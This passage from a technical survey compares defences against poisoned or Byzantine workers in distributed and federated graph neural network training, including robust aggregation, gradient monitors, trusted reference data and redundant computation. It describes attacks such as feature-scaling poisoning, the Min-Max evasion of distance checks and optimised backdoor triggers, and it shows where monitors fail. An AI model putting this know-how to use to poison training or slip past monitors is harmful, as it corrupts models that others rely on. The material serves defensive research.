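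Feature changes weaken the argument most. The bound on $A$ grows in proportion to the poisoned worker's features, and the plain mean's error bound grows with $A^2$. Tripling every feature once, as Disttack's rule can do, multiplies that error bound by 9, and five rounds of tripling multiply it by about 59,000. The error bounds for robust rules don't contain $A$. Disttack's abnormally large gradients suggest that the plain mean is a poor choice against it.

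Clipping each worker's gradient before averaging is a compromise, because it limits $A$ however the attacker changes the features. A threshold near the length of the largest honest gradient would leave the rare-class worker's contribution intact. In the four-worker example, a threshold of 4 clips a poisoned gradient of −1,000 to −4, which makes the mean 0. Clipping is then no better than the median under this attack, but the model still learns the rare class in a step where the poisoned worker sends 0.

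### Assigning nodes at random

Zhu and colleagues recommend avoiding differences between partitions by assigning each node to a random worker, which makes the expected gradients equal on all workers in their two-class model. They proposed this to improve ordinary training and tested no attacks, but it should also help robust aggregators, whose errors grow with the differences between honest workers.

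Random assignment works well for classes with many labelled nodes. If each worker has 10,000 labelled nodes and a class makes up 1% of them, most workers will have between 80 and 120 nodes of that class. But if a class has only four labelled nodes and there are four workers, each worker has a 32% chance of getting none of them.

Random partitions have another advantage when a worker drops out. Zhu and colleagues ran link prediction on the 1.3-billion-edge graph with one of three workers missing from the start, as would happen if an operator excluded a poisoned worker immediately. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true link always ranks first. With random partitions, the score fell from 85.8% to 85.5%. With METIS partitions, it fell from 84.1% to 82.1% on average, with a standard deviation of about four points, so the loss probably depended heavily on which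 partition was missing.

The drawback of random partitioning depends on what the system does with cut edges. In Zhu and colleagues' system, workers ignore them, so randomly assigning nodes to three workers leaves only a third of the edges. Even so, a GraphSAGE model trained on ogbn-papers100M classified 49.9% of nodes correctly with random partitions, compared with 49.2% with access to the whole graph. With METIS partitions, which kept 94% of the edges, it classified 43.5% correctly. Ignoring cut edges also stops false features from reaching honest workers, so this design would suit robust aggregation better than DistDGL does.

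Random assignment works less well with many workers. With 23 workers, it kept only 4% of edges, and the link-prediction score on an e-commerce graph fell to 80.7%, from 84.1% with three workers. A variant uses METIS to make 15,000 small clusters, then assigns whole clusters at random. With 23 workers, it kept 65% of the edges and scored 85.5%.

Huang and Lee attribute poor accuracy mainly to lost edges and restricted negative sampling, rather than to differences between partitions. In their link-prediction tests, Zhu and colleagues' random methods still performed clearly worse than training on a single machine, and METIS partitions did just as well as random ones once every worker could use the whole graph.

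Their findings do weaken the case for random partitioning as a way to improve ordinary training. But they combined workers' results by plain averaging, which lets differences between honest workers cancel out, whereas a median or Krum doesn't. Partitions that cause no trouble under plain averaging could therefore cause a lot under a robust rule.

Random partitioning is a doubtful defence in DistDGL. It increases network traffic and gives nearly every honest node some neighbours on the poisoned worker. The honest gradients would be more alike, but they could all reflect the same false features. If the poison comes from a ring of fake accounts, random partitioning also scatters those accounts over all the workers, leaving no clean majority for robust aggregation to rely on.

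Balancing the labels might be a better option for DistDGL. METIS can spread nodes with different labels evenly over the partitions while keeping the number of cut edges low. Zhu and colleagues decided against this because link prediction doesn't use node labels, and because only a small portion of nodes have labels even in node classification. But in node classification, only the labelled nodes serve as targets and produce gradients, so balancing those alone would remove much of the difference between workers. None of these papers tests label balancing as a defence.

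### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

An operator who can't change the partitions can make the gradients more alike before aggregating them. Bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, randomly divides the workers' gradients into groups of $s$, averages each group, and passes the averages to a robust rule. The groups change at every step, so an unusual honest worker isn't always the outlier. The variance between honest groups falls by a factor of $s$, but one bad worker corrupts its group's average, so the share of bad inputs to the rule can rise by the same factor.

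Groups of two were enough to improve accuracy in their tests. On the unbalanced digits split by class, with no attacker, the median's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6% and Krum's from 89.9% to 93.3%. Under the mimic attack, the median's rose from 64.3% to 78.6% and Krum's from 37.3% to 53.2%, but both remained well below the plain mean's.

Bucketing needs a reasonably large cluster. Sixteen workers make eight pairs, one of which contains the poisoned worker. Four workers make only two pairs, and because the median of two numbers is their mean, bucketing then removes all protection. This is the only reason it gives the better answer in the four-worker example, 1 instead of 0.

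Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each gradient with those closest to it, doesn't depend on a random draw. Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky grouping in bucketing may not reduce the differences between honest workers at all, and that the randomness adds uncertainty of its own. They proved that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

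With one bad worker, the leading factor is 0.53 in a cluster of 16 workers and 0.08 in a cluster of 100, so the guarantee improves much more in large clusters.

They compared the methods on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%. The table gives the accuracy (%) of each rule under label flipping and under the worst of five attacks:

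| Rule | Attack | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Label flipping | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Krum | Worst of five | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | Label flipping | 33.3 | 70.2 | 93.4 |
| Median | Worst of five | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | Label flipping | 36.9 | 70.2 | 94.8 |
| Trimmed mean | Worst of five | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

(The median and the trimmed mean are identical with bucketing because 17 workers make nine groups, and trimming four from each end leaves only the middle one.)

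Mixing was clearly better than bucketing for these three rules. It also makes the case for the plain mean less clear, since robust rules with mixing reached 93% to 95% under label flipping on very uneven data. Peng and colleagues didn't test mixing, and Allouah and colleagues didn't test the plain mean under attack, so we don't yet know whether the plain mean or robust rules with mixing would do better against false labels.

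Neither method can preserve the gradient for a class that only one worker holds. In the four-worker example, mixing turns the gradients 4, 0, 0 and 0 into 1.33, 0, 0 and 0, and the median is still 0. If one of 16 workers sends 4 and the rest send 0, bucketing in pairs gives one group average of 2 and seven of 0, and the median is again 0. A robust rule would have some basis for keeping the rare class's gradient only if the partitions changed so that at least one more honest worker held that class.

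## Detecting a poisoned worker and verifying its data and computation

An aggregator can't use a single step's gradients to distinguish a poisoned worker from an honest one that holds a rare class, because both produce unusual gradients. The operator needs more information, which can come from the worker's data, its gradients over many steps, a small trusted dataset, or repeating the worker's calculations.

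### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

The check that requires the least work guards against an attacker who edits a partition's files. When the operator partitions the graph, they compute a hash of every file and store the hashes on a separate machine. Each worker hashes its files again before training, and any mismatch means a file has changed.

A check at the start misses later changes, and Disttack, according to its pseudocode, alters the data in every training iteration. The operator could also sign each node's ID and features with a private key, so that honest workers can verify the features they request from other machines and reject any that were altered after signing. The poisoned worker could still train on altered features itself. In ogbn-papers100M, a node's features take up 512 bytes and a common type of signature takes up 64, so signing would add about an eighth to the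 traffic.

Another check is to compare workers' records of cut edges. In an undirected graph, the workers on both sides of a cut edge normally have a record of it, so the comparison would expose a deletion by the poisoned worker. Disttack's edge score favours removing cut edges, so this check would cover the edges Disttack is most likely to remove. It would not cover edges inside a partition, which have no second record.

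A matching hash shows only that the data have not changed since somebody computed the hash. Hashes and signatures therefore don't help if the data were already false or misleading when the operator recorded them. In the Weixin Pay graph, for example, a fraudster's misleading transactions are real events, so their records would get valid hashes and signatures.

Provenance records list where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and how it was processed. They can't show that a supplier told the truth, but once something else has raised suspicion, the operator can use them to find all the data from the same account or supplier and retrain without it.

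### Filtering nodes and edges

To find data that were false from the start, a program has to check whether they are plausible. The simplest method for a graph is to treat edges between nodes with dissimilar features as implausible and remove them.

Recent tests of such filters mostly concern backdoors. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against four attacks that add a trigger and a false label to a small set of training nodes. Three (GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) attach extra nodes as the trigger, while SPEAR changes a few features of existing nodes. The table gives the attack success rate on the Arxiv graph with 565 poisoned nodes, which is the percentage of test nodes with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

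| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Prune | 0.1 | 92.7 | 0.2 | 98.9 |
| RIGBD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| CoGBD | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Prune, the simple edge filter, fails against UGBA, which makes trigger nodes resemble the nodes they are attached to, and against SPEAR, which adds no edges. It is also unreliable against DPGBA, which still succeeded 91.7% of the time on Flickr. RIGBD drops edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change a lot, so it also misses SPEAR.

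CoGBD is Pan and colleagues' own method. It trains a small network to reconstruct each node's features $x$ and the combined features $m$ of its neighbours. The node's score is

$$e = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|m-\hat{m}\|^2 + \beta\|x-\hat{m}\|^2$$

where the hats mark reconstructions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The last term is large when a node doesn't fit its neighbourhood. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores and then trains the model to be less confident in the labels of the suspicious ones. On Arxiv, 3% of the training graph is about 4,000 nodes. Under SPEAR only 565 nodes were poisoned, so most of the flagged nodes must have been clean. Accuracy on clean test nodes didn't suffer, at 67.2% compared with 66.9% without a defence.

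A filter of this kind might also work against Disttack, which multiplies features by −1 or 3. If a node's features are all the same size and half are multiplied by each factor, the cosine similarity between the old and new features is 0.45, and the node will probably no longer match its neighbours. But CoGBD learns what is normal from the graph, so most nodes have to be clean. If an attacker has altered most of a partition, the operator would need to run the filter on the whole graph rather than separately on each worker. Pan and colleagues did not test against Disttack or in distributed training.

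### Nodes that the model learns too quickly

Another way to find poisoned nodes is to track the model's error on each node during training. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *LoSplit* that the error on backdoored nodes falls unusually early, because the trigger is an easy shortcut to the false label. In a graph, this early fall gradually spreads to nearby clean nodes, which makes the two groups hard to separate.

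LoSplit therefore picks the early epoch at which the errors differ most. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the errors and treats the group whose errors fall fastest as poisoned. Training then gives those nodes random labels and pushes the model away from the malicious label. On clean graphs, Jin and colleagues report almost no false positives and nearly unchanged accuracy. They also tested LoSplit on SPEAR, so Pan and colleagues seem mistaken in describing CoGBD as the first defence against both kinds of trigger. Their comparison didn't include LoSplit.

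LoSplit would be easy to distribute, since each DistDGL worker already computes the error on its own target nodes and would only have to report one number per node. However, it is unsuited to Disttack because it detects nodes that are easy to learn, as backdoored nodes are. Disttack changes features to increase the model's error and leaves the labels alone, so the errors on its nodes would probably stay high.

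### Comparing gradient norms and directions

An operator can monitor gradients without inspecting any data. At every step, each worker reports the norm of its gradient, and the operator compares it with the median across workers. To check direction, each worker subtracts its own gradient from the total after the all-reduce and reports the cosine similarity between its gradient and the mean of the others. These reports add two numbers per worker to each step's traffic. A poisoned worker would report them correctly, but a Byzantine worker could lie, so the other workers would have to receive its gradient and measure it themselves.

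Each measurement can detect an attack that the other misses. Suppose four workers train a model with one weight, and three of them send 1. If the poisoned worker sends −1, its norm is the same as the others', but it is the only one that points away from the mean of the others. If it sends −9, its norm is nine times the median, but the direction check fails. The check compares each honest worker's 1 with the mean of 1, 1 and −9, which is negative, so all four workers appear to point the wrong way.

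A norm alarm should react to peaks rather than long averages if it is to catch the pulses that Zhang and colleagues recorded for Disttack on sparse Reddit, which came about once every ten epochs. If a pulse lasted one epoch and tripled the norm, the ten-epoch average would be only 1.2 times its normal value. The alarm would probably miss Metattack and SGA, which hardly changed the norms on Arxiv or Flickr.

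An attacker who knows about the alarm could adapt by adding a penalty that keeps the gradient's norm within the normal range, similar to the one Disttack already includes for changing the homophily distribution. This would reduce the damage, because a gradient no longer than an honest one can at worst halve progress in a cluster of four workers, or cut it by an eighth in a cluster of 16.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of the Min-Max attack, which evades checks that compare distances between gradients. The malicious workers send the honest mean plus the largest shift that keeps them no farther from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. If the honest gradients are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the lowest value they can send is 0.8, which does little harm. If one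 honest worker has a rare class and the gradients are 4, 0 and 0, they can send 0, although the honest mean is 1.33. The attacker needs to know the honest gradients, so a poisoned worker could only approximate this attack.

Differences between honest partitions also cause false alarms. The honest worker that sends 4 has the largest norm in the cluster. In the earlier two-class example with uneven partitions, the two honest gradients were 106 degrees apart, so an alarm set at 90 degrees would flag both workers. Comparing each worker with its own past would help, because a rare class makes a worker unusual all the time, while a pulse is a sudden change. But if the attack starts at the first step, the worker has no clean past to compare with.

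Even if only 1% of honest readings set off the alarm, 15 honest workers, each giving one reading per epoch, would cause about 38 false alarms over 250 epochs. An operator should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to inspect the worker's partition, not to exclude the worker automatically.

### Correcting updates with trusted data

Comparing workers with a trusted dataset avoids having to decide which of them is normal. Xiao and colleagues' method, BR-DRAG, does this for federated learning, where each worker takes several training steps before it sends the resulting change in its weights. The server takes the same number of steps on a small clean dataset, the root dataset, which gives a reference update $r$. It then corrects each worker's update $g$:

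$$v = (1-\lambda)\frac{\|r\|}{\|g\|}\,g + \lambda r, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $r$. The first term gives the worker's update the same length as the reference, and the second pulls it towards the reference.

In their tests against attacks, Xiao and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5. An update in the same direction as $r$ then keeps its direction, one at right angles becomes an equal mix of itself and $r$, and one in the opposite direction becomes $r$. In general, the part of the corrected update that points along $r$ is

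$$\frac{1+\cos^2\theta}{2}\,\|r\|$$

The component along $r$ is never less than half the length of $r$, so no worker can push the model backwards relative to the reference, whatever it sends. A worker can push the model sideways by at most about 0.65 times the length of $r$. This is why BR-DRAG doesn't need an honest majority.

Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG on image classification with 40 workers, ten of which took part in each round, and a root dataset of 3,000 images. When 30% of the workers reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust at two levels of heterogeneity. FLTrust also uses a root dataset, but ignores every update more than 90 degrees from the reference. BR-DRAG still converged when 60% of the workers were malicious.

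The result depends on the root dataset. With 5% of it corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. Removing three classes from the root dataset also lowered accuracy, because the correction pulled honest workers' updates away from what those workers had learned about the missing classes. The server's extra work took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as a worker's local training on equal hardware.

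### Using clean data only where workers disagree

BR-DRAG applies the reference to the whole update. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses clean data only for the directions in which the workers' gradients vary most.

The server first measures this variation and finds the $p$ directions in which it is largest. If even the smallest of these $p$ variances is above a threshold, some gradients are probably malicious, so the server removes the most extreme ones and measures again. The final estimate is

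$$\hat\mu = P X_0 + (I-P)\,\bar{Y}$$

Here $X_0$ is the gradient from the clean data, $\bar{Y}$ is the mean of the remaining workers' gradients, and $P$ projects a vector onto the $p$ chosen directions. Suppose four workers send the gradients (1, 0.5), (1.2, 0.5), (−9, 0.5) and (−9, 0.5), and the clean data give (1.3, 0.9). The workers' gradients differ only in the first entry, so with $p=1$ and no removals, the estimate takes its first entry, 1.3, from the clean data and its second, 0.5, from the workers.

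Liu and colleagues tested their method with 500 workers, 20% or 80% of them Byzantine, and only 50 clean examples. In linear regression with 80% Byzantine workers, it did about as well as earlier methods when the model had 20 weights and clearly better when it had 100. It also generally did better when training a small network on handwritten digits. With 20% Byzantine workers, its advantage was slight.

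The theory is poorly suited to a small GNN cluster. It requires $p$ to be larger than $8/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the honest share of workers. Liu and colleagues used $p=5$ in their own tests, although the condition requires more than 40. The variance threshold must also exceed a quantity proportional to $1+2d/(\alpha m)$, for $d$ weights and $m$ workers. For a GCN with 82,000 weights and 15 honest workers out of 16, this factor is about 11,000, so the guarantee has almost no practical value. The proof also assumes that all workers' data come from the same distribution, which METIS partitions violate.

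Both methods can handle a malicious majority. This matters even when only one worker is poisoned, because false features from that worker can corrupt the gradients of most honest workers. In that case, a clean reference would still give the correct gradient direction, but a median would not.

### Choosing clean nodes from a connected graph

An operator can check 3,000 images one at a time, but a GNN's gradient also depends on the target nodes' neighbours, so checking only the targets' labels and features is not enough. With two layers and ten sampled neighbours per node, each target can bring in 110 other nodes. For 3,000 targets, that is up to 330,000 neighbours, more than the number of nodes in the Reddit graph. Many would be duplicates, but checking them all could still mean checking much of the graph.

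Fifty targets would bring in at most 5,500 neighbours, which is more manageable, but Reddit has 41 classes, so each class would have only about one target.

If the operator checks only the targets and fetches their neighbours from the shared store, false features can corrupt the reference just as they corrupt honest workers' gradients. An attacker who can create accounts could also link them to accounts the operator is likely to trust.

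Removing all edges to unchecked nodes would keep the reference clean, but the trusted nodes would then have fewer neighbours than nodes in the training graph, and their gradient could point in a different direction. An archived copy of the graph from before the suspected attack, if one exists, is probably a better source, though it would go out of date quickly if the graph changes daily.

The region the trusted nodes come from also matters. In the two-class example, a reference computed from an even mix of classes is 53 degrees from each honest gradient, so FLTrust would accept both workers. If the operator takes all the trusted nodes from the first partition, where 90% of the labels belong to one class, the reference is 106 degrees from the second worker's gradient. FLTrust would then discard everything that worker sends, and BR-DRAG would give the reference 64% of the weight in the worker's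 corrected update. Trusted nodes should therefore come from every partition, including the one that may be poisoned.

None of the tests with root datasets used graphs, so it is unknown how many trusted nodes a GNN would need.

### Computing every gradient three times

The remaining checks test whether a worker did its calculations correctly. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does this by having several workers compute the same gradients. It computes every gradient $2s+1$ times to withstand $s$ bad workers, or three times to withstand one.

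In the simplest version, the operator divides 15 workers into five groups of three. The workers in each group compute the same sum of gradients, and the server uses the sum that at least two of them return. The five correct sums give exactly the update that training without an attack would have produced, so the final model is the same. Robust aggregators don't guarantee this, because they only bound the error.

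Chen and colleagues proved that no system can recover the exact sum with fewer copies. The copies take a lot of computation, since 15 workers do the useful work of five. But the server does little work, and Chen and colleagues report training several times to orders of magnitude faster than with the geometric median, a robust rule that takes a lot of computation in large models. Gorbunov and colleagues' random validators use much less of the cluster's capacity, but a false gradient can affect training before they catch it.

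In a GNN, the three workers would also have to sample the same neighbours, so they would need the same random seed. The vote would have to allow for small differences between their results, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the last digits.

DRACO defines an adversarial worker as one that doesn't return the correct gradient for its assigned data, so a poisoned worker that computes its gradient correctly doesn't meet the definition. As with Gorbunov and colleagues' validators, workers that fetch the same false features compute the same gradient, so the vote is unanimous.

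If each of the three workers instead had its own copy of the partition and an attacker edited one copy, the other two workers would outvote the one using it. This redundancy would expose tampering that happened after copying, but it would still miss a fraudster's false records, which would be the same in all three copies.

### Checking signals between pipeline stages

Recomputing everything is too expensive for large language models, and SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, monitors the workers' output instead. It is for pipeline parallelism, where each worker holds only some of the model's layers. Workers pass activations forwards to the next stage and pass gradients with respect to those activations backwards. Trusted verifier machines between the stages keep a moving average of each signal:

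$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average signal from the workers at that stage. The verifier compares every new signal with the previous moving average, using four measures of distance, and flags a worker that exceeds the threshold on any of them. Five violations usually lead to a ban, but the count goes down again after 100 clean steps.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those were active at any one time. The table gives the F1 score (%), which combines the share of banned workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL caught.

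| What malicious workers sent | False activations | False gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100 | 100 |
| Random values | 100 | 100 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 100 |
| Correct values plus noise | 88.0 | 100 |
| Values near the edge of the normal range | 100 | 88.4 |
| Correct values with all signs reversed | 100 | 0 |
| Correct values with 10% of signs reversed | 100 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are surprising because reversing a gradient is the most obvious way to sabotage training. They probably occur because these gradients average close to zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the moving average as a correct one. The damage was small, with full reversal raising the final loss from 3.82 to 3.89, whereas some attacks raised it above 10 when there was no verification.

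The scores were lower in some harder tests. With a model of 1.2 billion parameters and 37.5% malicious workers, SENTINEL caught every worker that sent old activations, but five out of eight workers it banned were honest. It caught no workers that added noise to their activations.

The moving average was essential. In a test with delayed activations, 77% of the workers the verifiers banned were honest when they compared workers only with the current average, but none were when they used the moving average. This supports monitoring a GNN worker's gradients over time, though the figures come from a very different kind of model.

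SENTINEL assumes that honest workers hold the first and last layers, and it needs a warm-up period with only honest workers, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps. It doesn't check the weight gradients that workers combine by all-reduce, so it would not protect DistDGL's gradient synchronisation. The nearest equivalent to what it does check is the exchange of activations between partitions in full-graph GNN training. If a partition were poisoned from the start, its activations would form part of the moving average, and the verifiers would have no basis for flagging them.

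### Which check addresses which attacker

Most of these checks cover only one or two of the ways an attacker can act. Trusted data are the exception because they limit a harmful gradient from any source, but only if the operator can find clean nodes.

| Check | False records before partitioning | Edited partition files | Data changed during training | Invented gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes at the start | No | Yes | No | No |
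| Signed node features | No | Only features sent to other workers | Only features sent to other workers | No |
| Provenance records | Help to trace the source | Help to restore the original | No | No |
| Prune, CoGBD | If nodes don't fit their neighbours | If nodes don't fit their neighbours | Only if the filter runs again | No |
| LoSplit | Backdoors only | Backdoors only | Untested | No |
| Norm and direction monitoring | If the gradient stands out | If the gradient stands out | If the gradient stands out | If other workers measure the gradient |
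| BR-DRAG, Liu and colleagues' method | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| DRACO | No | Only with separate copies of the data | Only with separate copies of the data | Yes |
| SENTINEL | No | Only if activations change noticeably | Only if activations change noticeably | Only between pipeline stages |

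## What federated graph learning shows about attacks and defences

Nobody appears to have tried these checks against one poisoned worker in a GNN cluster. The closest tests come from federated graph learning, in which separate organisations train one model without sharing their data. Banks might do this to detect fraud, or drug companies to predict the properties of molecules.

### How a federation differs from a cluster

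The participants in a federation are *clients*, and a central server coordinates them. In each round, the server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own data, and the server averages the models they return:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_t^{(i)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients in the round and $\theta_t^{(i)}$ is the model from client $i$. If every client took a single gradient step, this averaging would give the same update as DistDGL. But clients usually take several, so a malicious client can repeatedly train its copy on a trigger before averaging dilutes the result.

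The server receives each client's model separately, so it can compare them. Clients don't fetch features from each other, so excluding a client from a round removes all its influence on that round. Federated tests therefore provide no evidence about false features sent across partition boundaries.

Most of these tests use graph classification, where each client holds many small graphs, such as molecules, and the model assigns one label to each whole graph. No edges run between clients, so this setting has no equivalent of METIS partitioning or cut edges.

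The attackers usually want a backdoor, while Disttack aims to lower accuracy for everyone. The tests therefore report both the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and the accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy). With only two classes, a model that gets 30% of graphs wrong will put some triggered graphs in the attacker's class by mistake, so a success rate of about 30% may mean that the attack had no effect.

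### One malicious client among five

Few tests have exactly one malicious client. The main ones are in *Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024), which compares a centralised attack, in which one client inserts a whole trigger, with a distributed attack, in which several clients each insert a different part of it. Most of its tests had five clients. The malicious clients change only their data, so they count as poisoned workers.

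The trigger is a random subgraph. In 20% of its graphs, the attacker picks some nodes at random, replaces the links between them with the trigger's links, and changes the graph's label to the target class. Each part of the trigger has a fifth as many nodes as an average graph. In NCI1, a set of molecules with about 30 atoms each, a two-part trigger would take up about 12 atoms, or 40% of an average molecule.

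On NCI1, the single client's attack succeeded around 100% of the time with a GCN. With GAT, the success rate was 17.5% higher when two clients attacked with separate parts. Both attacks did much worse on TRIANGLES, an artificial dataset with ten classes.

One malicious client with a two-part trigger lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points across five datasets and three models, and two malicious clients lowered it by 2.9. With a three-part trigger, the loss from a single client ranged from almost nothing to 9.1 points. Most of these losses are smaller than Disttack's, as one would expect from attackers who want the model to keep working. Accuracy didn't clearly fall when the single client poisoned more of its graphs, which Xu and colleagues attribute to most clients being honest.

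Their most useful result for a cluster concerns FoolsGold, a defence against groups of attackers. It gives less weight to clients that send similar updates, on the assumption that attackers with a common aim will do so. This can fail against a single attacker, which has no accomplices to resemble. On TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE, FoolsGold gave the malicious client a weight of 1 and all four honest clients a weight of 0. The attack's success rate rose by about 20%, and clean accuracy fell by more than 20%.

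This failure should carry over to a cluster, because it requires only that honest workers' gradients resemble each other more than they resemble the poisoned worker's. Random partitions would probably make it worse, since they make honest gradients more alike.

Two other defences also had serious drawbacks. RLR (robust learning rate) reverses the server's step for any weight when too few clients agree on its direction. It reduced clean accuracy to about 50% on both two-class molecule datasets. FLAME, which groups similar models and adds noise to the average, lowered the attack's success rate by around 10% on those datasets with GCN and GAT, but with GraphSAGE the success rate rose and clean accuracy dropped sharply.

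The link-inference experiment on Cora also had a single malicious client, but a Byzantine one.

### Opt-GDBA's fitted triggers

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, object that random triggers are not adapted to the graphs they are inserted into. Their attack, Opt-GDBA, adapts the trigger to each graph. One small network scores the nodes by their links and another scores them by their features. The attack places the trigger on the nodes with the highest combined scores, and further networks choose the trigger's edges and features. Each malicious client retrains these networks during federated training, so the attacker must be able to change data while training runs, as in Disttack.

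The experiments used 40 clients, or 20 on the smallest dataset. Between 10% and 30% of them were malicious, so there were always at least two attackers. The table gives results, as percentages, with 20% malicious clients. The random triggers had four nodes, and Opt-GDBA's had at most five.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, Opt-GDBA | Success, one shared random trigger | Success, separate random triggers | Success, Opt-GDBA |
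|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 73 | 72 | 57 | 63 | 99 |
| MUTAG | 74 | 72 | 48 | 52 | 95 |
| PROTEINS | 73 | 72 | 33 | 51 | 90 |
| DD | 73 | 72 | 33 | 40 | 86 |
| COLLAB | 75 | 73 | 37 | 54 | 86 |
| RDT-M5K | 53 | 52 | 40 | 57 | 90 |

An operator watching only clean accuracy would almost certainly miss a drop of one or two points. The shared random trigger had a 33% success rate on PROTEINS and DD, which is close to the normal error rate of 27%, so it may have had no effect there. Xu and colleagues' tests had much higher success rates, probably in part because they used larger triggers.

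The attack's success depended on both the position and the shape of the trigger. On BITCOIN, the success rate fell from 99% to 81% when the position was random, to 72% when the shape was random, and to 63% when both were random.

The backdoor also persisted after the attack stopped. In a test on MUTAG with 10% malicious clients and four-node triggers, the attack's success rate fell only from 84% to 82% after 200 further rounds of training on clean graphs. With 30% malicious clients and five-node triggers, it fell by 14 to 32 percentage points. An operator who finds a poisoned worker halfway through training should therefore go back to a model saved before the attack, because excluding the worker and carrying on may leave the backdoor in place.

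### FedShift's search after training

*Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FedShift, an attack that never changes a label. Each malicious client trains a small network to alter some nodes' features, so that the changed graphs move towards the target class but stay outside it. After federated training, the attackers use the finished model to adjust the alterations until it assigns test graphs to the target class.

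Most tests had four malicious clients among 20, 40 or 80. With four among 20, FedShift succeeded at least 98% of the time on five datasets. On the sixth, DD, it succeeded 88% of the time with two malicious clients among ten. Clean accuracy ranged from 61% to 93%, but the main comparison includes no run without an attack, so it doesn't show how much FedShift lowered accuracy.

The search after training accounts for much of this success. In a separate test with weaker settings, poisoning alone succeeded 61% of the time on average, and adding the search raised this to 86%. In an earlier attack, NI-GDBA, clients train on clean data and the attack relies only on such a search. It matched FedShift on three of the six datasets in the main comparison.

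This affects how to read the claim that FedShift evades FoolsGold, Krum and Bulyan, an extension of Krum. Liu and colleagues tested these defences with 10% malicious clients and reported only a combined score, the attack success rate $s$ multiplied by $a^s$, where $a$ is clean accuracy. Under Krum, FedShift averaged 0.55 and NI-GDBA 0.54. NI-GDBA's clients send no poisoned updates, so no aggregator can stop it by rejecting them. On Gossipcop, a dataset of news stories, Krum reduced the scores of all three attacks that rely on poisoning alone to 0.00. FedShift's high scores are therefore weak evidence that its poisoned updates got past Krum.

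A poisoned worker in DistDGL has the full model in memory, so it could run the same search, unlike a fraudster who only supplies records.

### Voting over subgraphs

Yang and colleagues published a defence along with Opt-GDBA. The defence works after training, so it doesn't matter how many clients were malicious. To classify a graph, it uses a hash function to sort the edges and the nodes' features into $T$ groups. It then makes a subgraph for each group, with all the nodes but only that group's edges and features. The model classifies every subgraph, and the most common answer becomes the graph's label.

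Changing one edge or one node's features affects only one subgraph, and so at most one vote. If the correct class $y$ gets $T_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ gets $T_z$, the result is certain to survive

$$m^* = \left\lfloor\frac{T_y-T_z+\mathbf{1}(y<z)-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\mathbf{1}(y<z)$ is 1 if the tie-break favours $y$ and 0 otherwise. With 22 votes against 8, six changes are safe even if the tie-break favours the other class. A seventh could produce a 15–15 tie. A trigger that alters four nodes and adds all six edges between them counts as ten changes, so it could overturn that vote.

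On BITCOIN, where normal accuracy is 73%, the defence guaranteed a correct answer against 13 changes for 44% of graphs when it used 30 subgraphs, and for 58% when it used 50. Guaranteed accuracy was also far below normal accuracy on MUTAG and PROTEINS. Extra training on subgraphs narrowed the gap on these three datasets but lowered guaranteed accuracy on the other datasets, which are larger or denser.

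In experiments, none of Opt-GDBA's successful triggers still worked under the vote, but the guarantee covers only graphs that the vote already classifies correctly by a wide enough margin.

The method wouldn't transfer well to node classification. With 30 subgraphs, a node's own features would appear in only one, and a node with ten links would have no links in at least 20 of them.

### FedTGE and one malicious client in ten

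Wan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*, tested node classification, the task in most of the cluster research. Their defence, FedTGE, uses a quantity called energy:

$$E(v) = -\log\sum_y e^{f(v)_y}$$

where $f(v)_y$ is the model's raw score for class $y$ at node $v$. A node with scores of 4 and 0 has an energy of −4.0, and one with scores of 1 and 1 has an energy of −1.7, so a clear prediction usually means low energy.

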